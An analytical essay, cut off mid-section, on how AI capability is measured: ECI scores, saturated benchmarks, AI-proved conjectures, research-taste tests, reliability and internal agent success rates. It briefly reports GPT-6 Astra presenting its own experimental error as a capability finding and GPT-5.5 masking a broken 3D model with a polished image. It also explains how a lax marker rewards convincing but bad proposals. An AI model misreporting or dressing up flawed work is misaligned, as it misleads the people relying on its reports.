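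The same thing happens with real scores. GPT-5 mini, with an ECI of about 142, got 78% on mock competition problems for strong high-school students and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set. GPT-5 nano, about three points lower on the index, got 8% on FrontierMath. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, explains that test writers have to choose between range and precision. A thousand questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range of ability precisely, but spreading them over a wide range of difficulty leaves few at each level, so the results are noisy.

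ECI scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. GPT-6 Astra scores 166, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162. Epoch requires results from at least four benchmarks before it scores a model, and scores can shift slightly whenever it adds new data.

A gap of two points is therefore weak evidence. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, also combines many benchmarks, but it reverses the order of the top two models. In the results OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 scores 65.7 on that index and Astra scores 61.2. Which model leads depends on which tests are included and how they are weighted.

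### Why a straight line can mislead

The three dated scores give a rough slope. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The index rose 20 points between the first two releases, or about 18 points a year, and 16 points between the last two, or about 15 a year. The difference is too small to count as a slowdown, since an error of three points in one score would remove it. These rates don't conflict with the speed-up that Epoch AI found on three measures, because Epoch was looking for a break between earlier models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model in September 2024, so most of the period covered by the three scores came after that change.

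Epoch AI designed the index to be linear, so in theory a rise from 140 to 150 is as impressive as one from 100 to 110. But Epoch warns that other things people care about may not rise linearly with it. When the index began, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so steady growth on the index meant exponential growth in task length. If that rule still held, the 16 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra would be 3.2 doublings, a ninefold increase. Applied to METR's two estimates for GPT-5, that increase gives Astra a horizon of 21 to 33 hours. The figure reported in November was about 40 hours, so the two measures still agree fairly well.

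Neither of them measures usefulness. A company can't leave an AI to process its invoices unsupervised until errors are rare. A ten-point gain that falls short of that level may save the company little money, while five more points may be enough to let the AI work unsupervised. Naam objects to converting ECI scores into horizons at all. By his calculation, the conversion produces 80% horizons 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

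Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, which is that nobody has a scale for AI capability on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same difference in temperature. Without one, a claim that progress is exponential or has hit a wall may reflect the scale more than the AI. This applies to the ECI because its equal steps depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch assumed. With a differently shaped curve, the same results could produce a trend that bends. The objection doesn't undermine rankings, since a model that does better on nearly every test is better, but it weakens claims about acceleration.

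A single score also relies on the assumption that tests have the same order of difficulty for people and AI. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, which makes it awkward to place both on one scale, so it tries using four separate abilities instead. This is especially important for AGI because every definition of it compares AI with people.

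### Saturated tests and unsolved problems

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports near-perfect or perfect scores on three difficult benchmarks. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems, ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments where it must work out what to do, and ExploitBench tests whether it can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI considers all three saturated. The same announcement has results on which the best models are far from the top:

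| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 7.8% | – |
| ExploitBench | 100.0% | 78.5% | – |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 96.0% | 94.6% | 93.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer, with partial credit) | 72.6% | 65.7% | – |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 60.3% | 59.9% | – |
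| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | 57.2% | – | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |

Astra scores four points higher than Sol on the ECI. From Sol to Astra, the score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 92 percentage points, while the score on LifeSciBench rose by less than half a point. AI progress over the summer therefore looks very large or close to zero depending on which of these tests is used.

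Scores also depend on how a test is run. OpenAI ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two changes to its testing software, which it says do not specifically target that benchmark, so the model may not account for the whole jump. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, still considered the result a step change, and found that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The effect of the testing method is clearer on AutomationBench, where Astra more than doubles Sol's score in OpenAI's table but leads by only nine points, 69% to 60%, in Artificial Analysis's own version of the test (2026).

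The hardest mathematics tests have little room left to measure progress, so unsolved problems have become a better gauge. Their answers cannot be in the training data, and their difficulty has no upper limit. OpenAI released Astra with two new results on prime numbers. One shows that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best bound of 240.

Far more famous problems have also been solved. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which optimization problems computers can solve even approximately. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of primes. The Lean community, whose language lets a computer check every step of a proof, certified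 it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In December, as *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

These cases are part of a wider pattern. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. He also tested whether AI succeeds mainly by finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement, and found no support for this. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

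The success rate on open problems is still low. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Retraction Watch reported that the company published solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9%, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. A human mathematician who made progress on 9% of the open problems they were given would be exceptional, so the low rate is weak evidence against the model's ability. Someone still has to sort the successes from the failures, but in mathematics a computer can do much of that work.

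### Which parts of the definitions these results meet

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, AI now has the first property on Anthropic's list for powerful AI, the intellectual ability of a Nobel Prize winner. Anthropic specified most disciplines, including biology and engineering, where the evidence is thinner. A score of 60% on LifeSciBench doesn't show whether AI has reached that level in biology, because OpenAI gives no score for a leading biologist on the same questions. The second property is the ability to use every interface a person uses. The 73% score on OSWorld suggests that AI is closer to this than it was but doesn't yet have it.

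Google DeepMind's Exceptional AGI requires performance at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. None of the scores in the table is a percentile, so they can't show whether a model has reached that level. The ARC-AGI-3 result is more relevant to Legg's Minimal AGI, which concerns tasks most people can do, but the benchmark covers only one narrow kind of those tasks.

Hassabis wants a system that forms its own scientific hypotheses, but people posed all of these famous problems. The proofs do contain original ideas. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said its proof introduces a completely new construction. But finding a new way to prove a given statement is a different ability from deciding which statement is worth ten years of work.

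A model can score well on tests without being able to do a researcher's job. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model matches or exceeds Fable 5.1 on many evaluations but "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers".

### Why training favours work a program can check

Reinforcement learning works only if something can tell a model's successful attempts from its failures. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to a programming problem and 12 of them pass the tests. Training makes the model more likely to take the steps that led to those 12, and the process repeats with the next problem. A program can mark each attempt in seconds, so the developer can do this millions of times.

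Newsroom America, summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a research direction as an example of work to which reinforcement learning is hard to apply. The result may take months to arrive, and it depends partly on luck and on who does the work. The developer could instead ask a person or another AI to mark the proposals, but then the quality of the training depends on the quality of the marking. If one proposal in ten is good, and the marker approves 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, it rewards 9 good proposals and 27 bad ones out of every 100. Three-quarters of the rewards go to bad proposals, and the model learns to write whatever made them convincing.

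Tasks with checkable answers also require judgment. A proof can be checked, but finding one requires many choices about which approach to try, and rewarding the finished proof also reinforces the good choices that led to it. Training on verifiable tasks can therefore improve some kinds of judgment, though it is unclear how much of that improvement carries over to fields without a final check.

Work that can't be checked quickly is also hard to measure. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* observes that tests of such work need compromises, such as an unreliable AI judge, and that most people probably rely on their daily experience with the models instead. The ECI has a similar gap because Epoch needs scores between 0 and 1, which excludes benchmarks that rank models through head-to-head comparisons of their outputs, such as WebDev Arena.

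In METR's tests, agents have repeatedly done better on tasks with easily verified results than on tasks that require judgment. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, found that when progress was easy to verify, agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating an adversary. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved before. On a separate, open-ended research task, the same model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. By the autumn, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

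It is harder to show that checkability itself causes the difference. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested several task properties that might explain where AI does well. It found little or no support for any of them, but attributed this mostly to its data and method. METR's time-horizon tasks are poorly suited to testing the effect of checkability because a program can mark all of them.

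### METR's judgment tasks

For the November update, Kinniment and colleagues chose judgment tasks that matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. This was a sensible choice because METR's staff design evaluations for a living and can recognize good ones. A good evaluation must measure something important, be hard to cheat on and separate strong models from weak ones, and no program can check all three.

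Newsroom America reports that METR's employees did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. It also reports that METR described newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These reports can both be true if the bar is competent work, since a competent proposal may still add nothing that METR would want to use. On that reading, the models' designs have improved from poor to passable within a year, but none has yet been worth adopting.

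In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This was probably the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset (LMCA), one of the five tasks in METR's September evaluation of Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper et al., 2026) describes 951 critiques of short argumentative texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated each critique on, among other things, how central its target was to the argument, how strongly it attacked that target, and whether its claims were correct.

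A model reads the text and the critique and gives its own ratings, each between 0 and 1. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which uses the dataset to test other models, describes one way to score these ratings. For a reasonably clear critique, half of the penalty is the model's error in the overall rating, a fifth is its error in centrality multiplied by strength, and the rest comes from its errors in the other ratings. Suppose a critique attacks the central claim of a text (centrality 0.9) but the attack fails, so the expert gives it 0.3 for strength and 0.3 overall. If a model gives 0.8 for strength and 0.7 overall but matches the expert's other ratings, its penalty is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.45, or 0.29.

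The test therefore measures agreement with particular experts, and philosophers often disagree. The comparison with people partly answers this objection, because human raters face the same disagreement and still did better than the models. The size of that gap matters a great deal for the forecasts, but the press accounts don't report it.

### Research taste

Research taste is the ability to pick promising problems and methods. Baig, Joren and Benton tested it in *TASTE* (August 2026) by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

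With only 92 pairs, a model that chose at random would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, so even the best result in August is barely distinguishable from guessing. For the same reason, the November scores don't show that models have got worse. The gap between 60% and the human score of 77% is too large to be explained by chance in the model's choices, though the human score is itself an estimate. The two rounds suggest that models have little of this ability so far, and give no sign that the newest ones have more.

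Results on other tests are more mixed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers that people published in 2026. The models proposed much the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. This comparison could reward imitation, since a brilliant idea that nobody else had would count as a miss, so the researchers also had experts review proposals without knowing who had written them. The proposals that matched no human paper did worst.

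*rTaste* (2026) tests how well agents propose experiments and how well they choose between them. Agents read a new paper and proposed five follow-up experiments that would take few resources to run. About three of the five met the benchmark's standard for the four larger models, compared with about one for the two smaller models. The agents were worse at judging their own proposals, and there was no evidence that their final choice was better than the first experiment they wrote down. This would be a serious weakness in an automated AI researcher, because a laboratory can generate ideas easily but has only enough computing power to test some of them.

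Part of the shortfall may come from missing information. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) tested ten models on judging 300 papers from six disciplines. Claude Fable 5 and three Qwen models scored between 20 and 33 without tools, and between 47 and 52 with a structured set of tools. The higher scores still earn only a grade D on the benchmark, but the models improved that much without new training, so not all of the weakness lies in the models themselves.

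### A delay or a slower trend

AI systems' judgment may be improving at the same pace as their performance on checkable work, but a fixed time behind it, because both depend on general ability or because developers eventually find ways to train judgment. Or it may be improving more slowly, because it gains only what carries over from training on other things.

Whether models trail on judgment tasks by a fixed delay or a growing one soon makes a large difference. Suppose that in November 2026 the best models can do 40-hour checkable tasks but only 5-hour tasks that depend on judgment, and that the first figure doubles every four months. The judgment figure is then three doublings, or one year, behind. If that delay is fixed, models will reach 80-hour judgment tasks in March 2028, the date of OpenAI's goal for an automated AI researcher. If the judgment figure doubles only every eight months,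 it will have reached 20 hours by then, and the delay will have grown to almost two years. These numbers are invented, but nobody has measured the real ones well enough to rule out either case.

METR's evaluation-design task is the best evidence that judgment is improving at all, and a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is encouraging. But these are only two ratings on a scale without numbers, and they are consistent with both readings. The TASTE results fit the slower trend better, though 92 pairs and three months between rounds are too little to establish a trend.

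To tell the two readings apart, researchers would need to give the same judgment tasks to several generations of models and have the same people score all the work without knowing which model did it. Otherwise the scorers' standards may rise as they see better work. The researchers could then compare when models first reached each level on the judgment tasks with when they reached the matching level on checkable ones. A delay that stays the same across levels, at twelve months for example, would support the first reading, and a delay that keeps growing would support the second.

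They would also need larger tests. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% between two models with reasonable confidence takes nearly 1,500 pairs for each model if the models answer separate sets, about 16 times as many as in TASTE. Experts have to label every pair, which is slow and expensive for the same reason that the work is hard to train on. METR's Matt Putz, who worked on the November update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

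## Reliability on repeated tests and in real work

GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about 40 hours is measured at a 50% success rate. Few employers would accept that rate from an employee. Powerful AI, as Anthropic defines it, must also be able to work alone for days or weeks. The developers' dates therefore depend on both whether AI can finish long tasks and how reliably it does so.

People use "reliable" to mean three things about a model. The first is a high success rate, such as finishing 80% or 99% of tasks of a given length instead of 50%. The second is consistency, which means succeeding on every attempt at the same task. The third is producing work a colleague would use without redoing it, which is often harder than passing an automatic check.

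A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Suppose two models each finish 80% of a company's tasks. Model A always succeeds at 80 of the company's 100 kinds of task and always fails at the other 20, while model B has an 80% chance at every kind. If the company runs each kind five times, A succeeds all five times at 80 kinds, and B at only about 33. Once the company knows which kinds A can do, it can hand them over without checking the results, but it has to check everything B does. If checking is quick, B may still be more useful, because trying again usually fixes B's failures but never fixes A's.

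Real models are somewhere between the two. GPT-5, for example, had mixed results on only about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, so repeated attempts would have helped only with those. Either kind of model might also produce work that passes every test but that nobody wants, such as a working program that the next programmer can't follow.

### How errors build up over a long task

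The usual argument that long tasks are hard for AI is that the chance of making at least one mistake grows with the number of steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task, it has a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps (0.99^100) and a less than 1% chance of finishing 500. To finish 100 steps 99% of the time, it would have to get 99.99% of steps right.

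This calculation assumes that mistakes are never corrected, but people notice many of their own. If an agent still makes a mistake at 1% of steps but catches nine out of ten before they do damage, only 0.1% of steps do lasting harm. Its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, and it has a 37% chance of finishing 1,000 steps. Catching half of the remaining mistakes would double that length to about 2,000 steps. An agent can therefore get much better at long tasks by catching more of its mistakes, even if it makes just as many.

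Agents can notice mistakes more easily when their work can be checked automatically. When a program fails its tests, the agent gets an error message and can try again. An agent that has chosen the wrong research question gets no such message, and may work on it competently for another 200 steps. This is one reason to expect the reliability gap between checkable work and work that depends on judgment to widen as tasks get longer.

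METR's data don't fit the simple calculation either. If a model made mistakes at a constant rate and none were corrected, its 80% horizon would be about 32% of its 50% horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon on the original suite was 2 hours 17 minutes, so its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes, but METR measured 25 minutes. GPT-5 failed at short tasks more often than the calculation predicts, probably because even a short task can include something the model can't do.

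The difference matters more as the required success rate rises. The table applies both patterns to a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, so its values are calculated rather than measured.

| Required success rate | Horizon with a constant error rate | Horizon with a curve as steep as GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 9 minutes |

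A model that can finish week-long tasks half the time might therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of a few minutes.

### Easy questions asked many times

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark by Kelly and colleagues, tests consistency on tasks that people find simple. In one of its 544 questions, the model has to look at a picture and count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. In others, it has to identify colours. The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

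Many benchmarks report a score called pass@k, the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in k tries. The exam uses a stricter score, pass^k, which counts a question only if the model gets it right on all k tries. A model with a 60% chance of answering correctly on each try would have a pass@3 of 94% and a pass^3 of 22%. The exam also groups questions into families of close variants, and a model gets credit for a family only if it answers every variant correctly on every try.

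The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistency across tries and variants, the same five averaged 86%. The drop could mean that the models sometimes miss a question they usually get right, or that a small change to a question reliably makes them answer incorrectly. In both cases, one success doesn't guarantee that a model will succeed again at nearly the same task.

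The researchers picked questions that models had previously got wrong, so 14% is not the failure rate to expect on ordinary easy tasks. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these errors than with text.

The exam is most relevant to Hassabis's definition of AGI, which requires consistency. By that standard, inconsistent answers to 14% of very easy question families are a real shortfall. They matter less for OpenAI's automated AI researcher, which has little need to count objects, though it does need to read charts.

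### What agents finish inside OpenAI and Google

On November 18, OpenAI published new figures on how well agents perform the tasks its own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports how often agents finished such tasks without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
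| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains in seven months, but the rates are still low for tasks that take a working day or less. They don't contradict OpenAI's September claim to have a research intern, because the intern works under human direction and the table covers only unaided work. But an intern who failed or needed help on two out of three day-long tasks would take up a lot of a supervisor's time.

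Human help makes a large difference to success rates. In OpenAI's September figures, agents worked unaided in less than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours. If the same was true in March, the 13% unaided success rate in the table would rise to more than 26% with human-aided successes included. This is only a rough estimate, because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports.

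Success rates varied widely by type of task. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. These results seem to conflict with the idea that AI does best where a program can check the work, because tests can check such code quickly, while deciding whether a training run looks unhealthy takes some judgment. But the coding tasks may have been longer, or have depended more on details of OpenAI's own systems that agents had no easy way to learn.

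The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers also complained in interviews about the quality of agents' work, criticising their judgment about research and using the phrase "AI slop". A session can count as a success because the code ran and the experiment finished, even if the researcher then rewrites half the code.

The success rates also depend on how OpenAI treats sessions with unclear outcomes. If it left them out in November, as it had in September, and 20 of every 100 sessions were unclear, the 46% would mean 37 successes, 43 failures and 20 unclear sessions. The true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. OpenAI's rates are more useful for comparing months and kinds of work than for measuring ability exactly.

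Google has released comparable data on its Gemini 4 Argon model, from which Naam derives an 80% horizon of about nine minutes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development but that people remained involved. Google's experience therefore seems similar to OpenAI's, although the two companies may define tasks and success differently.

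### Whether a colleague would accept the work

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October test in which Epoch AI had six models attempt 11 realistic tasks drawn from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Staff then marked the results against a rubric of requirements that a human employee's work would also have to meet.

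The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements. Epoch could safely hand over a task only if a model met 100% of the requirements, and its staff would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

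A score of 65% can be far from enough, partly because work is ready to use only when it meets every requirement. If a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one independently, it meets all ten about once in 74 attempts. At 95% per requirement, it would meet them all about 60% of the time, and at 99%, about 90%. Real requirements aren't independent, since a model that misunderstands the task will miss several at once. Even so, the share of work that is ready to use can stay near zero while the average score climbs, then rise quickly as the score approaches 100%.

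In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra didn't notice its own mistake. It ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. A competent researcher might make the same mistake, but would probably wonder why so many answers were blank.

Hong and her colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style, but it showed poor design judgment and put far too much information on its chart. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. In general, the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples.

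The test is also biased against AI. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch drops each task once AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones AI fails, however much of the job it has taken over. A better measure would keep the old tasks and show what share of staff time they represent.

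In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others on Epoch's tasks, and none met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest ECI scores, so leading on benchmarks still isn't enough to do these jobs unaided. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, people who use AI at work likewise report that they still mostly use it for part of a task.

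The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good, according to Human Progress' *A significant increase in digital labor automation*. The best agent automated 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared. Claude Fable 5 has since reached a new high, and the rate is rising rapidly.

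The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives an example of why the index still needs human judges. On a bathroom design project that required a 3D model, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. Someone who looked only at the picture would have thought the project was a success.

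### Naam's comparison of benchmarks and company data

Naam argues, based on data from inside OpenAI and Google, that METR's chart and forecasts built on it are badly wrong about how long a task AI can do. He attributes this to benchmarks' bias towards clear-cut tasks, and credits METR with working on the problem, most recently in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

He first converts an ECI score into the 80% horizon that METR would be expected to find, which is 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1. He then estimates the 80% horizon for real tasks from each company's data and divides the first horizon by the second. The ratio is 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, so the horizons for real tasks must be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

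OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of Naam's 12-minute estimate. I treated the two time bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints, and drew METR's S-shaped curve through October's rates of 46% and 35%. The curve reaches 50% success at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes, which is close to Naam's estimate.

The 80% horizon is fragile, however, because it is far shorter than any task in either band. If the success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, and at 38% it would have been 7 minutes. The 50% horizon would have stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 hours.

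Naam gives two other sets of ratios. The "model-matched" set uses ECI scores for the models behind each company's data rather than for the best models available. The other compares the company data with *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI soon far surpasses people.

| Source of the longer 80% horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's horizon | Ratio to Google's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI conversion, best models on September 1 | 133 | 177 |
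| ECI conversion, model-matched | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

One of the three objections Naam lists to his own argument is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. This objection seriously weakens the highest ratios. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and getting from there to 26.7 hours takes six doublings. The leading models gained only about 12 to 16 ECI points over that period, so each doubling would have to correspond to two or three points, compared with five under Epoch's original rule.

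METR's own results don't require the conversion. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours and the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons is the same as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon is about 7 hours. That is 36 times OpenAI's 12 minutes and 48 times Google's 9 minutes. These ratios are much smaller than 133 and 177 but close to the model-matched ratios. At 50%, where OpenAI's data are firmer, 40 hours is about 18 times the 2.2 hours from the fitted curve.

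The *AI 2027* ratios, by contrast, imply that the scenario's horizon was around 20 hours, well above what METR's results suggest. Much of the gap therefore comes from the scenario being ahead of the benchmarks themselves. The ratios are evidence against that forecast but only weak evidence about how well METR's tests predict real work.

The public models give little support to another objection, that Anthropic may be so far ahead of the other two companies that their data don't show what the best AI can do. Mantell and Stewart report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the ECI in October, with Gemini 4 Argon just behind. Fable 5.1 and Astra also tied on Epoch's staff tasks. The objection is still hard to rule out because Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures, which Naam criticises. An unreleased model could be better, but it would need an enormous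 lead to close a gap of this size.

The objection that some tasks were impossible is stronger. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in a system it can't access, or to make a flawed idea work. METR, by contrast, chooses tasks that a person should be able to finish. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, agents would have finished 54% of the possible two-to-four-hour tasks and 41% of the possible four-to-eight-hour ones. The 80% horizon would then be about 33 minutes instead of 16. If more than 20% were impossible, agents could never reach 80%, even if they finished every possible task. An 80% horizon from company data therefore depends partly on how often staff assign impossible tasks.

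METR's and OpenAI's human times may also not be comparable, because METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, its two-hour tasks might take METR's contractors four to six hours, which would shrink the gap by a factor of two to three.

### Harder tasks as agents improve

Naam lists three objections. Another is that people give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. A researcher who sees agents succeed at routine jobs will try them on more difficult ones, and will stop only when the failures waste more time than the successes save. The success rate could then stay the same for years while the agents became far more capable.

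OpenAI's customer data show the same tendency. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that, among individual users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the share who had given it at least one task of more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year. OpenAI's September report also found that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often.

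Sorting tasks by human time removes only part of this effect, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. Here is an invented case that reproduces OpenAI's figures for tasks of two to four hours:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Share of routine tasks | 90% | 40% |
| Success on routine tasks | 25% | 70% |
| Success on awkward tasks | 5% | 30% |
| Overall success | 23% | 46% |

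With March's mix of tasks, the October agents would have succeeded 66% of the time. The published figures would then show only about half of the real improvement, in percentage points. The figures could also overstate the improvement. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign, and The Rundown AI points out that the researchers may have learned to choose tasks that suit agents. In that case, some of the rise from 23% to 46% would come from better delegation rather than better AI.

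This affects Naam's claim about growth more than his claim about the size of the gap. He writes that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A curve drawn through the March figures in the same way as the October one gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. By October the 80% horizon had risen by only about a quarter, to 16 minutes, which seems to support him. But the 50% horizon had grown 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. That growth is slower than METR's 3.6-month doubling time, but it had not stalled.

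A change in what researchers delegate could produce this pattern. If they add tasks that agents can't yet do at all, the success rate falls at every task length, even where agents would otherwise nearly always succeed, and the 80% horizon falls most. To distinguish this effect from a real weakness, OpenAI could save a sample of the tasks its researchers delegated in March and run each new model on it, with the same people judging the results.

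Naam's most credible figures are 33 and 41, as estimates of the gap at 80% without allowing for impossible tasks or differences in human time. Allowing for those might bring the gap closer to ten. Even a tenfold gap would matter for the developers' dates. At METR's pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of tasks AI can complete grows tenfold in about a year and 33-fold in about a year and a half. AI's performance on real work would trail its benchmark results by that much time if it improved at the same pace, and by more if the five-month doubling in OpenAI's data is more accurate.

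## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

OpenAI's agents still fail or need help on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers give them, but an unreliable assistant can save a lot of time if its failures take little time to deal with. If AI is already making its developers faster, it will improve more quickly than it did in earlier years, and dates extrapolated from those years' growth rates are too late. For example, on an index that has risen 15 points a year, gaining another 45 points would take three years at the old pace and eighteen months at twice that pace.

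However, a growth rate for the past year already includes whatever help AI gave during that year. Shortening METR's latest doubling time to account for AI's help with research is therefore justified only if AI will help more in future than it did last year.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time evaluators. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast,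 Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", without mentioning that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. This omission matters because AI is weaker at work that depends on judgment, and METR is uncertain how progress on well-specified tasks relates to broader real-world ability.

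The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's estimates vary a good deal with the method:

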